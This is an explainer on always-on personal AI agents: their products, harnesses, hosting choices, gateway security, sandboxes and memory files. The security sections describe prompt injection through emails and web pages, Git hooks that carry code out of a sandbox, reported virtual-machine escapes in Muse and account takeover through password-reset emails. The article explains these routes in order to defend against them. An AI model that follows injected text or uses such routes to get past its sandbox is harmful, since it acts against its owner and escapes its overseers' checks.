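# Always-on personal AI agents and how they remember, use tools and talk to each other

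## What an always-on personal agent is and which ones people use

An always-on personal agent is a program built around an AI language model that runs around the clock for one person, its owner, and can act through the owner's files, accounts and web browser. These agents spread among software developers in early 2026, and several large technology companies now offer one to the general public.

The most detailed picture of a morning's work comes from *Claude Duet*, an advertisement by the AI company Anthropic for its own agent. The imaginary owner runs a chain of cafés. Shortly before 6 a.m., the agent finishes rebuilding the slides for an investor meeting. It then sends a short brief: a job candidate's other offer expires at 6 p.m., a company called Northfield has marked up a $410,000 contract renewal, and draft refunds are ready for 27 delivery orders that went wrong over the weekend. A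 new café opens in Chicago in 26 days, and the agent has made a 41-item checklist based on the last two openings. One item needs the owner today, a health permit with a $640 fee, and the form is already complete. The owner approves the payment, and the agent pays and asks the county for an inspection on November 6 or 7. After they discuss slide 6, the agent drafts an email to the investor and asks before sending it.

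Anthropic wrote the account of that morning to sell a product, so everything in it goes right. Reports from actual use are more mixed. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. His agent noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval. Meta employees who tested their company's agent, Muse, reported odder results. One message from Muse contained random bank account balances, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026), which cites a Reuters report. The article adds that most of the problems apparently came from a bug that Meta has since fixed.

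### The parts of an agent

The agent in the permit payment example is built around a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, the model only produces text, and it retains nothing from one call to the next.

Everything the model takes into account in a call has to fit into its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. For the permit, the window has to hold the owner's request, the county's web page and any notes from the last two openings. If the surrounding software leaves out a note, that note has no effect on the call.

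The software around the model is called the harness. It gives the model text, stores the files and carries out the actions the model requests. Two agents with the same model can behave quite differently if their harnesses supply different text or permit different actions.

To take an action, the model outputs a tool call, which is structured text that names the action, such as reading a file or paying $640 to the county, and gives its details. The harness recognizes the format, performs the action and adds the result to the context window, and the model then continues. Filling in a form can take dozens of these rounds. For some actions, the harness first checks an approval rule, a setting that determines what the agent may do alone and what needs the owner's consent. This is why the payment in Anthropic's example isn't made until the owner approves it with a tap on the phone.

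Prompt injection is text in a web page, message or file that the model mistakes for an instruction from its owner. It is possible because the owner's words and everyone else's end up in the same context window. If a stranger sends an email asking for the last ten invoices, the model may produce the tool call that sends them.

### What separates an agent from a chatbot

Chatbots also have a model and a harness, and many make tool calls. The first difference is that a personal agent starts work without being asked. Usually a timer, which OpenClaw calls a heartbeat, wakes it at intervals to check whether anything needs doing. Duet checks its owner's connected accounts every few hours. Anthropic chose that interval because nonstop checking would use up a subscriber's allowance much faster, according to Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*. OpenAI's agents,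 called dots, do what the company calls proactive research when idle. Riley explains that their connections to the owner's apps are read-only during that time, so they cannot send or change anything.

The second difference is persistent memory, meaning files or databases that remain after a conversation ends and that the harness loads into later ones. In Meta's example of a dinner party, Muse can account for the friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations, even if the owner mentioned them only once.

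Third, the agent acts with its owner's credentials. It sends mail from the owner's account and makes purchases at the owner's expense. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all describe ways for the agent to use a stored login without the model seeing it. Mail the agent sends still looks to the mail provider much as if the owner had sent it.

A chatbot with saved preferences clearly falls outside this definition, because it sits idle until the user types something. It may remember that its user is a vegetarian, and it may even have some access to accounts. Since October 27, 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to connect iCloud Mail and Calendar and let the chatbot update their appointments, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

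A scheduled script is a harder case for the definition. A twenty-line script might log in to a mailbox at six every morning, download new invoices and keep a list of those already saved. It runs without a prompt, has a kind of memory and uses the owner's password, so it meets every criterion. Yet few people would call it an agent, because its author fixed in advance everything it can do. The definition therefore also has to include the language model. In a personal agent, the model picks the next step based on what it finds in the mailbox, which makes the agent useful for jobs nobody foresaw but also harder to predict.

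Some features of ordinary chatbots now fall in between. On the day OpenAI introduced dots, it also let ChatGPT users set up automations that start when something changes in a connected app, such as a summary whenever new information arrives in a work channel. The language model starts without a new prompt and has access to an account, but the user has chosen both the trigger and the job. It seems fair to call this a very narrow personal agent. Its owner has the same concerns as the owner of a dot, on a smaller scale.

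The third property excludes some products that go by the same name. OpenAI has previewed "specialist" dots, which are company agents that an employer sets up for a single task, such as processing invoices. Each has its own identity and credentials. An agent like Instinct, which makes calls from its own phone line, is a less clear case, but it still books tables or cancels subscriptions on its owner's behalf, with whatever account access the owner has granted.

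### OpenClaw

Always-on personal agents became popular through OpenClaw, a free and open-source harness by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk’s answer to Claude Cowork* traces their breakout to OpenClaw's release in November 2025. An owner installs OpenClaw on a computer, connects it to an outside company's model, such as Anthropic's Claude, one of OpenAI's GPT models or the Chinese DeepSeek, and then talks to it in a messaging app like Telegram, Signal or Discord. Its instructions for particular tasks come in folders called skills, which sometimes also contain code.

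Steinberger first published OpenClaw on November 24, 2025, under the name Warelay. It grew out of Clawd, an assistant he had built earlier and named after Claude. The project became CLAWDIS on December 3 and Clawdbot on January 2, 2026. After trademark complaints from Anthropic, he renamed it Moltbot on January 27, keeping to a lobster theme. Three days later he settled on OpenClaw because he had never liked the sound of Moltbot. Guides from that winter may use any of these names.

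In the week of the last two changes, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network for agents, and interest in OpenClaw rose with it. By March 2 the project had 247,000 stars on GitHub, the site where developers share code, and 47,700 forks, which are copies that other people can modify. Starring a project takes one click, so these numbers measure attention better than they measure how many people run the software every day.

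On February 14 Steinberger announced that he would join OpenAI and that a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, would take over stewardship of the project. In March the Chinese government restricted OpenClaw in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing security. At about the same time, several Chinese cities announced measures to build an industry around it, and Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on it. The foundation released version 2.0, officially v2026.8.1, on August 30, 2026, with faster installation, a redesigned interface and cloud sessions that several people can share.

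OpenClaw remains a tool for people with some technical skill. One of its own maintainers warned early on that anyone who cannot use a command line should avoid it. Smaller alternatives serve much the same audience. NanoClaw, for example, runs the agent inside containers, a standard way to isolate a program from the rest of a computer, and Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, is another open-source harness that owners install themselves. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing ClawPilot, a desktop environment built on OpenClaw, among its own staff. The Indian Express now lists a Microsoft agent called Autopilot among the competitors in this market.

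### The consumer products

Google was early among the large companies in releasing an always-on agent. It opened Gemini Spark to American subscribers of its AI Ultra plan in May 2026. LatestLY's *Gemini Spark Now Available for Ultra Subscribers in US* describes an agent that follows goals and schedules across Google's office apps and can run up to 15 tasks at a time. Moon (2026) reported in *Google is expanding access to its Gemini Spark agentic AI assistant* that Google gave more users access in July.

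SpaceXAI, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX, followed on August 11 with Grok Bot, which it developed with the coding company Cursor. An owner can create several Bots with different jobs, and they can hand work to one another. At first, only the most expensive subscriptions included Grok Bot. By November, the cheapest one that did was Cursor's $20 plan, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI Grok Bot availability just keeps growing*. The article also mentions early users who had to supervise some jobs more closely than the advertising implies. Grok Bot was still in beta at that time.

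Meta's Muse, launched in the United States on September 8, brought the idea to a much larger public. The basic version is free and needs no technical setup, and owners message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. UA.News' *Meta’s Muse reached 10.2 million US downloads in 40 days* reports estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower of 10.9 million downloads in the first 40 days and 2.5 million people using the app on October 16. Meta's own numbers are similar. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on an October 21 earnings call that more than 10 million people had created a Muse agent and that about a quarter of them used it on a typical day.

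The figure of 2.5 million a day is probably the best measure of real use. Downloads partly reflect promotion, since Sensor Tower estimates that Muse accounted for 39% of Meta's advertising spending in October. But 23% of American users were still using the app after two weeks, compared with an average of 16% for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. According to internal data from a few weeks after the launch, published in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, more than 4 million people used Muse in some way each week, but only a little over 3 million typed a request. Some of the others may just have read what Muse sent them, which is a normal way to use an agent that starts conversations itself.

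Muse reached Canada in September and the United Kingdom in November. Two British regulators spoke with Meta before the UK launch. The Paypers reports that Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the data protection authority, and that talks with the competition authority led to changes in the app's terms and conditions.

OpenAI introduced dots on September 29, at a presentation where they faltered a few times. They were initially for subscribers to ChatGPT's Business Premium plan and its Pro plan, which then started at $100 a month, though Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had to wait. According to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, OpenAI began extending dots to the $20 Plus plan and to those European countries on December 2, but gave no date for free accounts. Only Pro users can text a dot by iMessage or RCS,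 the successor to SMS. It is unclear how many people have a dot. The totals in dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026), 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, are for ChatGPT as a whole.

Anthropic followed on October 21 with Claude Duet, a research preview with a waiting list for American subscribers. People Matters' *Anthropic brings Claude Duet AI agent app to India* reports that the company has since extended the preview to India, where business customers on its Team plan can use a public beta. Anthropic aims Duet at professionals and small-business owners, while Muse does more household errands.

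The startup Instinct shows how much investors expect from such agents. Owners text or call a phone number instead of using an app, and the agent books restaurants, orders groceries or cancels subscriptions. The service is free, and Nexithon Technologies' *Instinct's $10 Billion Bet* (2026) notes that the company has disclosed no revenue. Investors nonetheless put in $1 billion on September 28, at a valuation of $10 billion. Instinct opened by invitation in the summer and passed 100,000 users within weeks. On November 22, that was still the latest figure, and newcomers still needed an invitation or a place on the waiting list, according to Lebanon24's *من شركة ناشئة إلى تقييم 10 مليارات دولار.. ما قصة إنستنت؟*. Muse had about 25 times as many users as Instinct on a single day in October.

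| Agent and launch | Host | Model | Interface | Price | Availability | Latest user figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, November 24, 2025 | Owner's computer or a rented server | Owner's choice | Messaging apps | Free software; the model may cost extra | Open download; restricted in Chinese state bodies and banks | 247,000 GitHub stars, March 2 |
| Gemini Spark, May 2026 | Google's cloud | Gemini 3.5 at launch | Task panel, Google's office apps | AI Ultra subscription at launch | US at launch, more users since July | — |
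| Grok Bot, August 11, 2026 | Cursor's cloud | — | Desktop and iOS apps | From $20 a month | Beta for subscribers | — |
| Instinct, summer 2026 | Instinct's own machines | — | Text messages, phone calls | Free | Invitation or waiting list | Over 100,000 |
| Muse, September 8, 2026 | Meta's cloud | Muse Spark | App, WhatsApp, web | Free within limits; $20 or $100 a month for more | US, Canada, UK | 2.5 million a day, October 16 |
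| dots, September 29, 2026 | OpenAI's cloud | GPT-6 Astra at launch, more models since | ChatGPT, Slack, Teams; texting for Pro | From $20 a month | Supported markets, including the UK and EEA since December 2 | Only for ChatGPT as a whole |
| Claude Duet, October 21, 2026 | Anthropic's cloud | Claude Opus 5.5 | iOS and Android apps, claude.ai | From $20 a month | Preview in the US and India | — |

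### Whose computer it runs on

OpenClaw often runs on its owner's own device. The consumer products in the table run on machines that the vendor supplies, and the owner's phone mostly serves to exchange messages with them. A practical reason is that a sleeping laptop cannot check the mail at 5:48 in the morning. With permission, a dot can also work directly on its owner's laptop.

Installing an agent at home does not necessarily keep all its data there. If OpenClaw uses Claude or a GPT model over the internet, each call sends the company that runs the model everything in the context window, including any emails or files the harness has put there. The harness and the stored notes stay on the owner's disk. Meta states that Muse keeps both the agent and the person's data in a virtual machine, a walled-off computer simulated on Meta's servers. Judging a cloud agent therefore also means judging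 the vendor, including how well it isolates each customer's machine from the others.

Renting out all these computers is expensive. Zuckerberg has said Muse's computing demands are one reason Meta has not launched it worldwide, and Banyan Hill reports that he wants to make the agent more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

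## Choosing where the agent runs and who can reach it

An owner can install OpenClaw on their everyday computer, a spare machine or a rented server, while most consumer products run in the vendor's cloud. Where the agent runs affects which files and logins it can damage or leak, and who besides the owner can read its data.

| Host | What a mistake or an intruder could reach | Who else can read the data | Cost in convenience |
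|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday computer | Connected accounts, personal files, saved passwords, sites the browser is logged in to | The company that runs the model, for anything in the context window | Almost none, but the agent stops when the computer sleeps |
| Spare machine at home | Connected accounts, files copied to the machine, possibly other devices on the home network | The company that runs the model | A second computer to buy, update and leave on |
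| Rented server | Connected accounts, files copied to the server | The company that runs the model and, in principle, the hosting company | A monthly fee, and remote access that the owner has to secure |
| Vendor's virtual machine | Connected accounts, files stored there, and other customers' data if the isolation fails | The vendor | Very little setup, but the vendor sets the limits |

Connected accounts appear in every row because the logins move with the agent. An agent that can delete mail from a laptop can also delete it from a server in another country. A separate host protects only the other things on an everyday computer. According to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*, OpenClaw needs passwords, browser history and cookies to work as designed. Many jobs need far less, but an everyday computer holds all of it anyway. Cookies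 are a particular risk because websites use them to recognize browsers that have already logged in. Anyone who copies one can often enter the account without the password.

Many people apparently bought a Mac mini just for OpenClaw in early 2026, according to Cruz's analysis for the security company Bitsight, *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. A spare machine like this helps only while it stays separate from the owner's everyday computer and accounts. As OpenClaw explained in its security guide of May 2026, an owner can pair the agent with a Mac elsewhere and let it run commands there. If that Mac is the owner's everyday computer, the agent can again reach everything on it. Logging in to a personal Apple or Google account on the spare machine can have a similar effect, because passwords and files may sync to it.

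A small rented server costs about $5 a month, stays on all night and has no connection to the home network. But its owner has to reach it over the internet, and many early users set up that access badly.

### How the gateway handles a stranger's message

Messages reach an OpenClaw agent through the gateway, a process that runs around the clock and passes messages and timer signals to the model. To connect the agent to Telegram or Discord, the owner creates an automated account and gives the gateway that account's access token, which works like a password. For WhatsApp, the gateway stores an account's login in a file.

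When an unknown person sends a direct message, the gateway by default replies with a short pairing code and keeps the message from the model. If the owner approves the code with a command, that person's later messages go through. Codes expire after an hour, and each channel can have only three requests waiting, so a spammer cannot flood the owner with requests. Owners who don't want strangers to get any reply can instead use an allowlist, a fixed list of approved senders. They can also turn direct messages off or open them to everyone, though OpenClaw recommends opening them only as a last resort. In group chats, the gateway checks whether the group is on a list and usually requires the message to mention the agent.

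Everyone the owner approves shares the agent's permissions. If the owner approves a sister so that she can ask when the family is free for dinner, she can also ask for the owner's mail if the agent can read it. OpenClaw can keep each person's conversation separate, but this does not give each person separate permissions. OpenClaw therefore recommends separate gateways, with separate credentials, for people who do not trust each other.

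Text from unapproved people can also reach the model. If an approved person replies to a stranger's message in a group, the gateway by default sends the quoted text to the model along with the reply. The contextVisibility setting can filter it out. Emails and web pages that the agent opens during a task do not go through the pairing check.

### Gateways on the open internet

The gateway also provides a control panel, a web page where the owner can chat with the agent and change its settings. On an ordinary installation, only programs on the same computer can connect to it. To use it from elsewhere, owners can set up an SSH tunnel (an encrypted connection to their own machine) or a private network such as Tailscale that links only their devices.

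Many early users found this too much trouble. Cruz describes two shortcuts they took. Some installed a reverse proxy on the server, a program that accepts connections from the internet and forwards them to the gateway. Every visitor then appeared to be connecting from the server, and in the worst case got in without a password. Others turned on a setting that skips the check of the visitor's device. The gateway still required a password or token, but it accepted even the single letter "a".

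An intruder who gets into the control panel can use whatever the owner has connected, such as a mailbox or a company's private code. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy gateway and recorded the first probes within minutes. Some attackers ignored the model and tried to run commands directly through the gateway.

Censys, which scans the internet for reachable machines, found 21,639 exposed instances on January 31, 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Its report *OpenClaw in the Wild* says most still required a token. Bitsight found more than 30,000 between January 27 and February 8. That total covers distinct instances seen over 13 days, so the number online at any one time was probably lower. Both companies may have missed some instances, because Censys searched for control panels with either of the project's two previous names in the title a day after it was renamed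 OpenClaw, and Bitsight's daily scans covered only the default port.

Other counts are higher. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 instances at 28,663 internet addresses. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) gives 63,070 for March 31, based on Censys data, and describes this as a sharp fall from a peak in February. None of these numbers measures break-ins. An instance with a long random token is much harder to enter than one with the password "a", and most of the counts include both.

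The developers have since made the worst mistakes harder to make. The first release under the name OpenClaw removed the option to run the gateway without any login. Version 2.0 blocks network installations that would expose the agent without authentication, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. OpenClaw's *Security* explains that the ready-made container still accepts connections from other machines by default, so it needs a strong login. The command `openclaw security audit` checks an installation for such problems.

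### What a sandbox stops

A sandbox limits which files, networks and programs the agent's actions can reach. OpenClaw's usual sandbox is a Docker container. The container has its own file system but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the rest of the computer.

According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, which describes the software as of April 2026, by default the container has no network connection and uses a separate working folder. If the model runs a command that deletes every file it can find, the owner loses the contents of that folder but not their photos.

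The gateway runs on the host computer, outside the sandbox container, and so does any tool the owner has exempted. In a mode called "non-main", group chats run in the container but the owner's main conversation does not. Owners can share folders from the computer with the container, and if they allow writing, the agent can change or delete the original files. OpenClaw blocks some risky folders, such as the one with the keys for logging in to other computers. Its developers do not regard the sandbox as a perfect security boundary.

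Shared folders can also carry code out of a sandbox. Docker warns users of its agent sandboxes about Git hooks, which are scripts in a programming project that run automatically during normal work. If an agent writes a hook inside the sandbox, the hook may run on the owner's computer the next time the owner works on the project. Hooks do not appear in the usual list of changes, so the owner has to check them separately.

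Even a perfect sandbox would not protect connected accounts. If the agent has permission to send mail, a badly judged email to a client does the same damage wherever the agent runs.

### The Register's criticisms of OpenClaw 2.0

OpenClaw's sandbox is off until the owner turns it on, which Brandon Vigliarolo criticized in his August 31, 2026 review of version 2.0 for The Register. He also criticized OpenClaw for not encrypting stored secrets such as passwords, and its new shared sessions for lacking network and file-system boundaries. In his view, the release made OpenClaw easier to install without making it secure by default.

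The maintainers' documentation from October, which wasn't written as a reply to the review, describes OpenClaw's defaults as conservative and points to the local-only gateway, the pairing codes and the restrictions on groups. These defaults mostly control who gets in, so they don't answer two of The Register's complaints, which are about what happens after an intruder has entered or the agent has made a mistake. In the May guide, the maintainers also defended letting the agent run commands on the computer without asking. They consider this a deliberate convenience for a single owner who trusts the setup, and owners can restrict it.

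The missing encryption matters most if someone steals the computer or copies a backup. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* lists many files that may contain logins or private messages, and recommends encrypting the whole disk. Disk encryption helps if the computer is switched off when it is stolen. While the computer is running, any program with permission to open the files can read them, and an always-on agent's computer is nearly always running. Running the gateway under a separate user account keeps other people's programs on the same machine from reading its files.

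The agent may also be able to read the secrets. OpenClaw lets owners replace passwords in its settings with references to a separate store. But OpenClaw warns that this does not stop the agent from opening old plain-text copies in folders it can reach, so owners also have to delete those copies.

OpenClaw's developers largely agree with the criticism of shared sessions, which they introduced so that families and teams could work with the same agent and hand over tasks. According to Help Net Security, the developers say that the access controls for these sessions are not a security boundary. Whoever operates the gateway can also watch conversations live, even in incognito mode. Shared sessions may be fine for a couple who already share passwords, but not for an office where some people shouldn't see the payroll.

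NanoClaw isolates agents in containers as part of its basic design, which helps owners who would never have turned on a sandbox. They still have to choose carefully which folders and accounts to share with the agent. In its coverage of OpenClaw 2.0, VentureBeat wrote that NanoClaw has a smaller attack surface (fewer places for an attacker to try) and could suit organizations that want tighter limits.

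### Muse's virtual machine and the cloud computer of a dot

Each Muse user's virtual machine has its own kernel, unlike a container, so it is generally harder for a program to break out of. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes two separate areas in each machine. The agent, its tools and the owner's working files are in a container because they will come into contact with hostile web pages and emails. The security software and the stored logins are outside it. Even if the agent gains full administrator rights inside the container, it has no special rights outside.

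When Muse books a table, its request to the restaurant's website first goes to the Sentinel, a separate process that the agent cannot override. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026), the Sentinel lets the request through if an existing rule covers it and otherwise asks the owner.

AI Central's *Zuckerberg's Persistent Assistant* explains that the model works with a placeholder for the booking site's password, and another program inserts the real password as the request leaves the machine. If a hostile page tricks the agent into revealing its login, the attacker gets only the placeholder. The page might still trick the agent into making an unwanted booking, because the login works for any request that the Sentinel allows.

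This is a stronger design than OpenClaw's standard setup, but it has had serious flaws. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) draws on internal Meta posts and an anonymous Meta source. It reports that in the weeks before launch, engineers found several ways for an agent to break out of its virtual machine. At least one could have let an ordinary user reach sensitive Meta databases. Meta began a large repair effort on August 27, less than two weeks before the launch. The source called some of the protections "half-baked" and said many senior engineers consider a massive data breach inevitable. Koebler notes that a security rush before a major launch is not necessarily unusual.

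Another flaw resembled the reverse-proxy mistake that left early OpenClaw gateways open. Muse's test machines accepted requests that carried a label from a local proxy, but after a system change, outside requests could carry the same label. About four months before the launch, a researcher used this flaw to reach Meta employees' conversations and access tokens. Meta fixed the problem and paid $300,000 for the report, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*.

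Meta learned of another problem after the launch. The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found* describes a flaw that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine, including emails and files. But the attack would only have worked if the user asked Muse to process a link to a malicious page and then pressed "allow" on a security notice, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*. Meta lowered the flaw's severity rating and made the warning more prominent.

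Meta can also get into the machines. Its policies forbid looking inside, but David Singleton, a vice president in its AI division, has acknowledged that it is technically possible, SiliconANGLE reports. The planned Muse Confidential VM would encrypt the entire machine with a key that only the owner holds. In September Meta promised it for "later this year". It was not part of the launch, and as of early December there is no clear sign that it has shipped. Meta also promised independent audits of the design but gave no date, according to AI Central. Owners who do not see the option in their app should assume that only company policy keeps Meta's employees out.

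A dot's connections are read-only while it does research on its own initiative, whereas Muse relies on the Sentinel to judge each request. For many owners, the larger difference is that a dot can also work on their laptop if they allow it. This may bring back the risks of an everyday computer, so anyone who chose a dot to keep the agent away from personal files should refuse permission.

### An example of reducing access

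A hypothetical owner runs OpenClaw without a sandbox on her everyday laptop. She has connected her mailbox, her calendar, a cloud drive and an online shop with a saved payment card. She has never connected her bank, but her browser is logged in to it. The table shows her setup as she makes three changes, one after another.

| What the agent can reach | Everyday laptop | After moving to a spare machine | After adding a separate mailbox | After switching to read-only access |
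|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files on the laptop | Read, change, delete | — | — | — |
| Bank website | Use while logged in | — | — | — |
| Main mailbox | Read, send, delete | Read, send, delete | Forwarded copies only | Forwarded copies only |
| Other accounts, through password resets | Take over | Take over | — | — |
| Calendar | Read, change | Read, change | Read, change | Read |
| Cloud drive | Read, change, delete | Read, change, delete | Read, change, delete | Read |
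| Online shop | Place orders | Place orders | Place orders | Place orders |

The spare machine protects the laptop's files and her bank account, but her mailbox is still a major risk. Many websites let users reset a forgotten password through an emailed link. Someone who controls the agent could request these links and take over accounts she never connected to it.

She therefore disconnects her main mailbox from the agent and creates a new one for it. The main mailbox forwards only invoices, delivery notices and invitations, so the password links no longer reach the agent. But the agent's emails now come from an address her clients don't recognize, so she sends the important ones herself.

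With read-only access to the calendar and the drive, the agent can no longer move a meeting or delete a contract. It can still leak their contents, because it can read them and send mail from its own address. It also can't add appointments, so she has to enter them by hand. The shop doesn't offer a read-only login, so she deletes her saved card and pays for each order herself. She could instead keep the card and require approval for purchases.

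## Deciding what the agent remembers and how it forgets

Disconnecting a mailbox stops an agent from reading new mail, but anything it wrote down about the old mail stays in its notes. It needs notes because the model's own knowledge is in its weights, billions of numbers that the developer set during training. Chatting doesn't change the weights, and many other people usually use the same ones, so the harness has to save facts about the owner and load them later.

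Both steps can fail. Suppose that on October 5, while planning a birthday party, an owner tells her agent, "My sister is allergic to nuts." On November 20 she asks it to book a table for four, including her sister, and doesn't mention the allergy again. The agent can warn the restaurant only if her October message was saved to a file and is loaded back into the context window before the booking.

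### The files in an OpenClaw agent's memory

OpenClaw keeps most of its memory in plain text files, which the owner can read and change in any text editor. The table follows OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, which describes the software as of October 2026.

| File or store | Contents | Who writes it | When the model sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md, SOUL.md | Working instructions; the agent's personality and tone | The owner | At the start of every session |
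| USER.md | The owner's preferences, relationships and current projects | The agent, at the owner's request | At the start of a session |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | Nightly consolidation, or the agent at the owner's request | At the start of a session |
| Daily notes, such as memory/2026-10-05.md | Observations from that day | The agent | When a search finds them |
| Session transcripts | Whole conversations | The harness | When a search finds them |
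| SQLite index | Search data, and a record of where each entry came from | The harness | Only through search results |
| DREAMS.md | A diary of what consolidation changed | Nightly consolidation | Never; it is for the owner |

SQLite is a common type of small database that needs no separate server. The column on who writes each file describes the intended use, but an agent with permission to edit its working folder can also change AGENTS.md. OpenClaw also makes an exception for recent daily notes. It loads those from today and yesterday when the owner starts a fresh session with `/new` or `/reset`.

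If the owner had written "Remember that my sister is allergic to nuts", the agent should have put it straight into one of the files that load every time. In OpenClaw's USER.md, such entries should be dated directives, for example "Always tell restaurants about my sister's nut allergy." OpenClaw bases this on the PrefEval benchmark, in which models stopped following a preference after a handful of turns even though it was still in the context window. Repeating the directive close to the new request helped more than elaborate search methods.

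But the owner only mentioned the allergy in passing. The agent probably adds a line to that day's note, and the harness saves the transcript. The fact can then reach the November booking either if a search finds the old note or if consolidation has already copied the fact into MEMORY.md.

### How a search finds an old note

The harness cuts the notes into short chunks and, as OpenClaw's *Memory search* explains, searches them in two ways at once. Keyword search looks for the exact words of the query, which works well for names and order numbers. Vector search looks for similar meaning. A second AI model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like an arrow, and texts with related meanings get arrows that point in similar directions.

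The usual measure of how well two arrows line up is cosine similarity. For a query q and a note n, it is

similarity(q, n) = (q₁n₁ + q₂n₂ + q₃n₃ + …) / (|q| × |n|)

where |q| is the length of the arrow, the square root of q₁² + q₂² + q₃² and so on. The result is 1 for arrows in the same direction and 0 for arrows at right angles.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the query "restaurant for a guest who can't eat almonds" has the embedding (2, 1, 0) and the allergy note has (2, 2, 1). The top of the fraction is 4 + 2 + 0 = 6, and the two lengths are 2.24 and 3, so the similarity is 6 / (2.24 × 3) = 0.89. A note about car insurance with the embedding (0, 1, 2) gets only 0.20. Keyword search would probably have missed the allergy note, because the word "nuts" isn't in the query.

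OpenClaw then halves a note's score for every 30 days of age. On November 20 the allergy note is 46 days old, which leaves about 35% of its score, or 0.31. A note from the day before about the sister's train might match the query much less well, scoring 0.50 before the reduction for age, and still rank higher with 0.49 after it. The agent can also give an entry an importance from 1 to 10 when writing it, which raises or lowers its rank. The scores of entries in MEMORY.md do not fall with age.

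A larger problem is that someone or something has to start the search. The model can call the search tool at any time, but "book a table for four" gives it little reason to. OpenClaw can also have a separate helper agent search old notes and conversations before the main agent replies. By default, it does this only if the owner's message refers to the past and the quick automatic checks have found no strong match. The booking request doesn't refer to the past, so an allergy recorded only in a daily note can easily go unnoticed, however good the search is.

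Search also affects privacy. OpenClaw uses an OpenAI model for embeddings by default, so an owner who chose Claude for the agent may be sending her notes to a second company. She can run an embedding model on her own computer instead, which takes a download of about 0.6 GB.

### What compaction loses

A conversation that goes on all day eventually fills the context window. The harness then has a model summarize the older messages and keeps the recent ones word for word. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the full conversation stays on disk, but the model then receives the summary in place of the older messages. By default the summary preserves identifiers such as booking codes, but ordinary sentences have no such protection.

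Suppose the birthday dinner is a surprise, and at nine in the morning the owner tells the agent not to write to her sister about it. By evening the summary might read, "The owner is organizing a birthday dinner for her sister, four people, Saturday." This covers the day's work reasonably well, but if the owner then asks the agent to send the invitations, its context window no longer contains the instruction to leave the sister out.

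OpenClaw tries to prevent this with a memory flush. Just before compaction, the harness reminds the agent, in a turn the owner doesn't see, to save anything important to its notes. The model still has to identify what is important. The flush also needs write access to the agent's working folder, so OpenClaw skips it in sessions where the sandbox allows only reading, a restriction owners may choose for safety.

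An owner can also start compaction herself and tell the model what to keep, for example with `/compact Focus on the party and what my sister must not know`. The conversation then continues from the summary alone, unless she has set an amount of recent text to keep.

Saving a note doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, either. According to OpenClaw, memory can record what the owner has allowed but cannot enforce it. If an email to the sister would do real harm, the owner should block it with an approval rule.

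### How consolidation promotes a note

Consolidation is a scheduled pass that sorts recent notes and moves some of them into long-term memory. OpenClaw calls it dreaming and runs it at 3 a.m. by default. Version 2.0 turned it on for everyone, according to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, so older guides that describe it as optional are out of date. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* describes three phases:

1. The light phase reads recent daily notes, transcripts and records of past searches. It removes duplicates and makes a list of candidates.
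2. The REM phase looks for themes that keep coming up and records which candidates belong to them.
3. The deep phase scores the candidates and drops those below fixed thresholds. It gives the rest to a model together with the current MEMORY.md, and the model chooses which to add, which to merge with an existing entry and which should replace one.

Only the deep phase changes MEMORY.md. The model outputs a list of decisions, and ordinary code carries them out using text from the original notes. This keeps the model from rewording facts, but the model can still merge two entries that don't belong together.

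The score is a weighted sum of six signals. The table shows the calculation for the allergy note a week after the owner mentioned it. The weights are OpenClaw's. The values are invented, and assume the allergy came up that week while the owner was choosing a cake, packing snacks and planning a brunch.

| Signal | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance (how well the note matched the searches that found it) | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
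| Frequency (how often it came up) | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.192 |
| Query diversity (how many different searches found it) | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.135 |
| Recency | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.107 |
| Consolidation (whether it came up on several days) | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| Conceptual richness (how many concept tags it has for its length) | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.030 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.814 |

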